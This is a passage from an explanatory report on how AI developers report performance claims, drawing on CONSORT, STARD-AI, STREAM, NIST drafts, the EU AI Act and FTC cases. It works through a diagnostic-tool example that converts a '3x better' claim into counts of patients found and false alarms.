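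Rewriting a program also removes most of the work that AI speeds up least. Nobody has to decide what the new program should do, because the old one already does it, and when the tests leave a question open, the agent can run both versions and compare them. The share of the work that AI speeds up, which limits the overall gain under Amdahl's law, is therefore close to 100%. Few other jobs are like this. A team building a new product has no old version to copy, and its tests are only as good as its guess about what customers want. Even in a rewrite, users may depend on behaviour that no test covers, and they will find out after the switch if it has changed.

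A rewrite can also be out of date on the day it is finished. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project has said that copies of curl in Rust already lacked some 200 of the original's fixes by the time they were complete. A faster rewrite misses fewer fixes. If a program gets 100 fixes a month, an 11-day rewrite misses about 37, while one that takes a year misses 1,200.

Bun and GitHub own the programs they rewrote, so they can retire the old version and work only on the new one. Someone who copies another project's program has to carry over every later fix for as long as the original keeps changing. The amount of work depends on the number of fixes, and a figure for how quickly AI wrote the first copy doesn't include it.

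## Reporting AI results to people who must decide

A buyer can recalculate a multiplier only if the developer has published the rates behind it. Anthropic published them for its Firefox test but not for its 45-fold rise in code, and no general rule required it to publish them in either case. Medical researchers have detailed reporting rules, while AI developers have several voluntary ones. Advertising laws require evidence for a claim but seldom specify which figures to publish.

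### Medical reporting guidelines

Leading medical journals expect the authors of a randomised trial to follow a checklist called CONSORT. Under the current version, CONSORT (2025), authors report the result for each group and the size of the effect with a confidence interval. If the outcome has two possible values, such as alive or dead, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect. They also have to list harms in each group and, under a later item, discuss how far the results apply elsewhere. (The checklist's "baseline data" are the patients' age, health and so on at the start of the trial, not the baseline of a multiplier.)

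An example table in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* compares exercise with usual care after surgery. At six weeks, 46 of 150 patients with usual care (31%) had moderate to severe pain, against 28 of 153 (18%) who exercised. The table gives the effect as an odds ratio of 1.90, which a reader could mistake for the ratio of the two rates, 1.7. Because the table also gives the rates, the reader can work out that exercise spared about 12 patients in 100 from moderate to severe pain.

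The guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends giving both the ratio and the absolute difference, because ratios apply better to other groups but can exaggerate an effect on a rare outcome.

Most trials do not follow this rule. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both relative and absolute effects. The 8% comes from *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which counted only trials that gave both with confidence intervals. It concludes that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, since the rate in each group plus one kind of effect arguably conveys the full picture. The relaxed rule would suit product announcements, which could keep the multiplier and print the two rates beside it.

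Three newer guidelines adapt the medical rules to AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems, including the software version, how people used its output, and an analysis of its errors. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older guideline that calls for a table of correct and incorrect results among both ill and healthy people. The results of Microsoft's first test of its diagnostic AI could have filled only half of that table, because the test included no healthy patients. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, covers research on language models in health care.

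These rules apply only to papers, and their effect depends on how strictly journal editors enforce them. A company that publishes a careful paper can still put "four times more accurate" in its press release.

Rajkomar and colleagues, who found that health benchmarks contain few questions about long-term illness, want a similar rule for benchmarks. Their "query profile" would list what kinds of questions a benchmark contains and whom they concern. Children and older adults account for over half of clinical encounters but less than 11% of the benchmark questions the researchers examined. With a query profile, a children's hospital could see that a benchmark score is almost no evidence of how well a chatbot would serve its patients. The proposal would not require anyone to show that a chatbot does worse for children or older adults, just as CONSORT does not require researchers to test a drug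 on people they left out.

### Voluntary guidance on testing AI

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models. NIST describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary and written mainly for technical staff. It took comments until 31 March, and an international guide still linked to the draft in July.

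The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 includes practices for reporting statistical uncertainty, publishing test details, and qualifying claims to fit the evidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes these practices but argues that an average score is not enough. Princeton researchers tested 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

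Suppose two AI agents each complete 90 of 100 office tasks. One always fails the same ten, so the office can give those ten to its staff. The other has a one in ten chance of failing any task on each run, so it would complete only about 59 of the tasks in all five of five runs. Staff would have to check all of the second agent's work, even though both agents have the same score.

Uncertainty in AI results is also hard to measure. NIST report AI 800-3 tested a statistical method on results from 22 models and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

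*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers several of the problems in this report. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends that evaluators who compare AI with an alternative use a validated and statistically robust baseline, such as human performance. They should also test under conditions close to actual use and have people check a sample of any automatic grading. The network left out how to interpret results, which is where most buyers need help.

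AI developers also have a checklist modelled on medicine's, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer that compares the model with people should describe how it recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's, while one that makes no such comparison should explain why and offer a different one. The checklist also covers the margin of error and the number of runs. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead. Companies that regard their test data as trade secrets could do the same.

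Three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), applied STREAM to model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report and that no report met the other seven. Google's report gave confidence intervals for one test where the other two did not, but it left out human experts' scores, which made its model look less capable than it was. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest.

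OpenAI's report shows how a test format can hide progress. Its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer, a multiplier of 1. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a multiplier of 1.26.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the report omitted at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Measurements reported by several organisations are a small minority and may not be typical, but a buyer should be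 wary of a multiplier that rests on a gap of a few points between scores from different sources.

Reuel and colleagues built a website that presents the same evidence in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. But most of the missing items are technical settings, and a hospital manager could have all of them and still not know their own hospital's baseline.

Benchmarks also need better descriptions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and ends with a checklist for building new ones. According to Gülen (2025), in *Oxford study finds AI benchmarks often exaggerate model performance*, about half of the benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure, and few of their creators use sound statistics to compare models.

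Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), written for policymakers, is the easiest guide for a reader with no technical training to use. It is built on three questions: what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A reader can use them to spot a poor comparator or an artificial test quickly, but a buyer who finds a mismatch still has to work out how much of the claimed gain remains.

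NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments of an AI system's real-world effects. NIST followed it on 24 November with a draft on *uplift*, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. The Oxford chatbot study and METR's first programming trial both measured uplift.

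### Legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring staff or deciding on loans, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and by what metric. The Act does not require them to compare that accuracy with anything. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

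According to a footnote in the international network's guide, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires evaluations to show that their results would hold under real conditions. This requirement applies to tests of dangerous abilities and does not cover productivity claims in product announcements.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company that advertises an accuracy figure without adequate evidence. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and that Workado had developed it for academic writing. A coin toss would score 50% on such a test if half of the texts came from AI. Workado paid no fine, but agreed to stop making accuracy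 claims without reliable evidence and to keep that evidence on file.

Neither Workado nor Evolv, the weapons-scanner company, had to publish a set list of figures. The Texas settlement over one error in 100,000 went further by obliging the company to define its metric. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who follows it | Figures it requires | What a buyer may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
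| CONSORT | Authors of randomised trials | Result for each group, absolute and relative effects, confidence intervals, harms | The same figures in the announcement |
| STARD-AI | Authors of diagnostic studies | Correct and incorrect results among ill and healthy people | Effect on patients' health |
| STREAM | Developers who volunteer | Human or other comparator, uncertainty, number of runs | Field results |
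| NIST's benchmark draft | Evaluators who volunteer | Uncertainty, details of the test | Field results |
| EU AI Act | Sellers of high-risk systems | Level of accuracy and its metric | Comparator |
| US advertising law | All advertisers | Evidence for whatever they claim | Any particular figure |

A diagnostic study that follows the medical rules also gives the base rate among its participants. But researchers often recruit a much higher share of ill people than a clinic would see, so the buyer still has to supply the local rate.

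### From "3x better" to 15 more patients

Suppose a company announces that its AI tool is "3x better than doctors" at finding a serious disease. In its test, the tool found 90% of the ill patients, while doctors who could not see the patients' records found 30%. A group of clinics considering the tool sees 10,000 patients a year, of whom 100 (1%) have the disease.

The clinics' doctors have access to records and find 60% of ill patients. In a trial at ordinary clinics, the tool found 75%, a smaller share than it found on test files, because real records are messier.

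| Comparison | Without the tool | With the tool | Multiplier | Extra patients found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's test, doctors without records | 30% | 90% | 3 | 60 |
| Company's test, usual practice | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Field trial, usual practice | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 15 |

Each correction halves the number of extra patients, but the multiplier alone shows little of this. Fifteen more patients a year could still be an excellent result for a dangerous disease.

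The announcement also omits false alarms. Usual practice wrongly flags 3% of healthy patients, and the tool 8%. Among the 9,900 healthy patients, the tool would raise 792 false alarms a year instead of 297, an increase of 495. The clinics would have 33 additional false alarms for every additional ill patient they find (495 ÷ 15). The share of alarms that are correct would fall from 17% to 9%.

### The break-even rule

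Whether 33 is too many depends on what a false alarm costs and what it is worth to find an ill patient. Call the value of finding one more ill patient V and the cost of one false alarm C. With b for the base rate, Δs for the rise in sensitivity and Δf for the rise in the false-positive rate, the tool is worth using if

V / C > ((1 − b) × Δf) / (b × Δs)

For the clinics, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.15) = 33. The tool is worth using if the benefit of finding one more ill patient outweighs the harm of 33 false alarms.

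Doctors can answer that without putting a price on a life. If a false alarm means a second blood test, most would probably accept 33 false alarms to find one treatable cancer. If it means a biopsy with a risk of infection, they might not. V is also smaller when early treatment makes little difference, or when some of the extra cases would never have harmed the patient.

If each follow-up costs $200 and the company charges $2 per patient, the clinics would spend $99,000 following up the extra false alarms, $3,000 following up the 15 extra ill patients and $20,000 on the tool, or about $8,100 for each additional patient found. A manager can weigh any time saved against this cost. If the tool shortened every consultation by half a minute, the clinics would gain about 83 hours a year, enough to give ten minutes to each of the 495 false alarms.

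The clinics should also ask how the tool performs at a less sensitive setting. Suppose it finds 66% of ill patients there, with the same 3% false-positive rate as usual practice. It would then find six more patients a year than usual practice without adding false alarms. The more sensitive setting would find another nine but add 495 false alarms, or 55 for each of those nine patients. That may be more than the clinics are willing to accept, and they can't see it from the overall average of 33 false alarms per extra patient.

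The rule hardly matters for some tools. For example, the AI routine in the Swedish breast-screening trial added only about one false alarm for every 11 additional cancers it found.

### A one-page statement

The company could give the clinics all of this on one page. The ranges below assume that the field trial had 20,000 patients in each group, 200 of them ill.

**Results in ordinary clinics, per 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill**

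| | Usual practice | With the tool | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 | 75 | 15 more (6 to 24) |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 25 | 15 fewer (6 to 24) |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 297 | 792 | 495 more (450 to 540) |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 17% | 9% | 8 points lower |

| | |
|---|---|
| Compared with | Doctors who had full records and followed their normal routine |
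| Price of each extra patient found | 33 additional false alarms |
| Where the figures come from | Randomised trial, version 2 of the tool, paid for by the company |
| Not measured | Whether patients recover more often or live longer |
| Laboratory result | 90% found, against 30% for doctors without records |

The ranges matter most in the top row. With six extra patients found a year, there would be about 80 false alarms for each, and with 24 there would be about 20. If the trial had included only 50 ill patients per group, the range would have run from 3 fewer patients found to 33 more, and the company could not have claimed any improvement over usual practice.

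The page shows results as counts of people, a format that many participants in the statin trial preferred, so readers don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

Two American trials published in 2009 give better evidence that such a page can work. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a "drug facts box", a short table of how people fared with and without the drug. Among readers of the box, 72% correctly stated how much a statin lowered the risk of heart trouble, compared with 9% of readers of the ordinary advertisements. The participants were members of the public reading about medicine, so managers reading about software might do better or worse. A company could find out by showing the page to 30 customers and asking them how many more patients the tool would find.

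Other kinds of claim need different rows:

| Claim | Main count | Cost to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer factual errors | Answers with a serious error per 1,000, old and new model | Time people spend checking answers |
| More software flaws found | Distinct flaws that developers confirmed | Reports that developers checked and rejected |
| Faster programming | Hours per finished task, including review | Hours of repair in the following month |

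### Can an announcement be this short?

A table doesn't suit a headline, but the essential figures fit into one sentence of 25 words: "In clinics, the tool found 75 of 100 ill patients, against 60 with usual care, but wrongly flagged 8% of healthy patients instead of 3%." The announcement can link to the full page. Medical authors regularly fit more into a sentence. An example sentence in the guideline on crossover trials compares deaths among hospital patients on two stomach drugs and gives the counts, both rates, the relative and absolute effects, and both confidence intervals.

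Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than length. A company that reports 15 more patients per 10,000 looks weaker than a rival that reports "3x better", even if the rival's tool is worse. No single company has much reason to go first. Large buyers can change that by rejecting bids that lack the one-page statement, so every bidder has to print the same rows.

A new product may have no field results. Its maker can write "not yet measured" in the field-results row and give the laboratory rates with the comparator. The hospital then knows it would be running the first field trial, and can ask for a discount or a right to cancel.

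### Buyers with different base rates

Companies can also object that they do not know how common the disease is at each clinic. They do not need to, as long as they publish the sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. The buyer can then use the local base rate, and the company can print a few examples. With the same tool and 10,000 patients:

| Share of patients who are ill | Extra ill patients found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra patient |
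|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 500 | 333 |
| 1% | 15 | 495 | 33 |
| 5% | 75 | 475 | 6 |
| 20% | 300 | 400 | 1.3 |

A specialist clinic in the bottom row should probably buy the tool, and a service that screens healthy people in the top row probably should not. The break-even rule also gives the base rate at which the decision changes. If a clinic would accept R false alarms to find one more ill patient, the tool is worth using when the base rate is above

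Δf / (Δf + R × Δs)

For a clinic that would accept 100 false alarms, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 100 × 0.15), or about 0.33% of patients. For one that would accept only 10, the figure is 3.2%.

This works only if the sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same from one clinic to another, and they may not. Patients with the disease at a specialist clinic tend to have a more advanced form, which is easier to detect, and patients without it often have other conditions that look similar. The group of clinics can check the false-positive rate on its own patients. In about five weeks it would see 1,000 of them, enough to measure a rate of 8% to within about two percentage points. But only ten of the 1,000 would have the disease, and the group would need two years to see 200 who did. For the sensitivity, it has to rely on results that the company pools from many sites, which is possible only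 if every site counts the same things.
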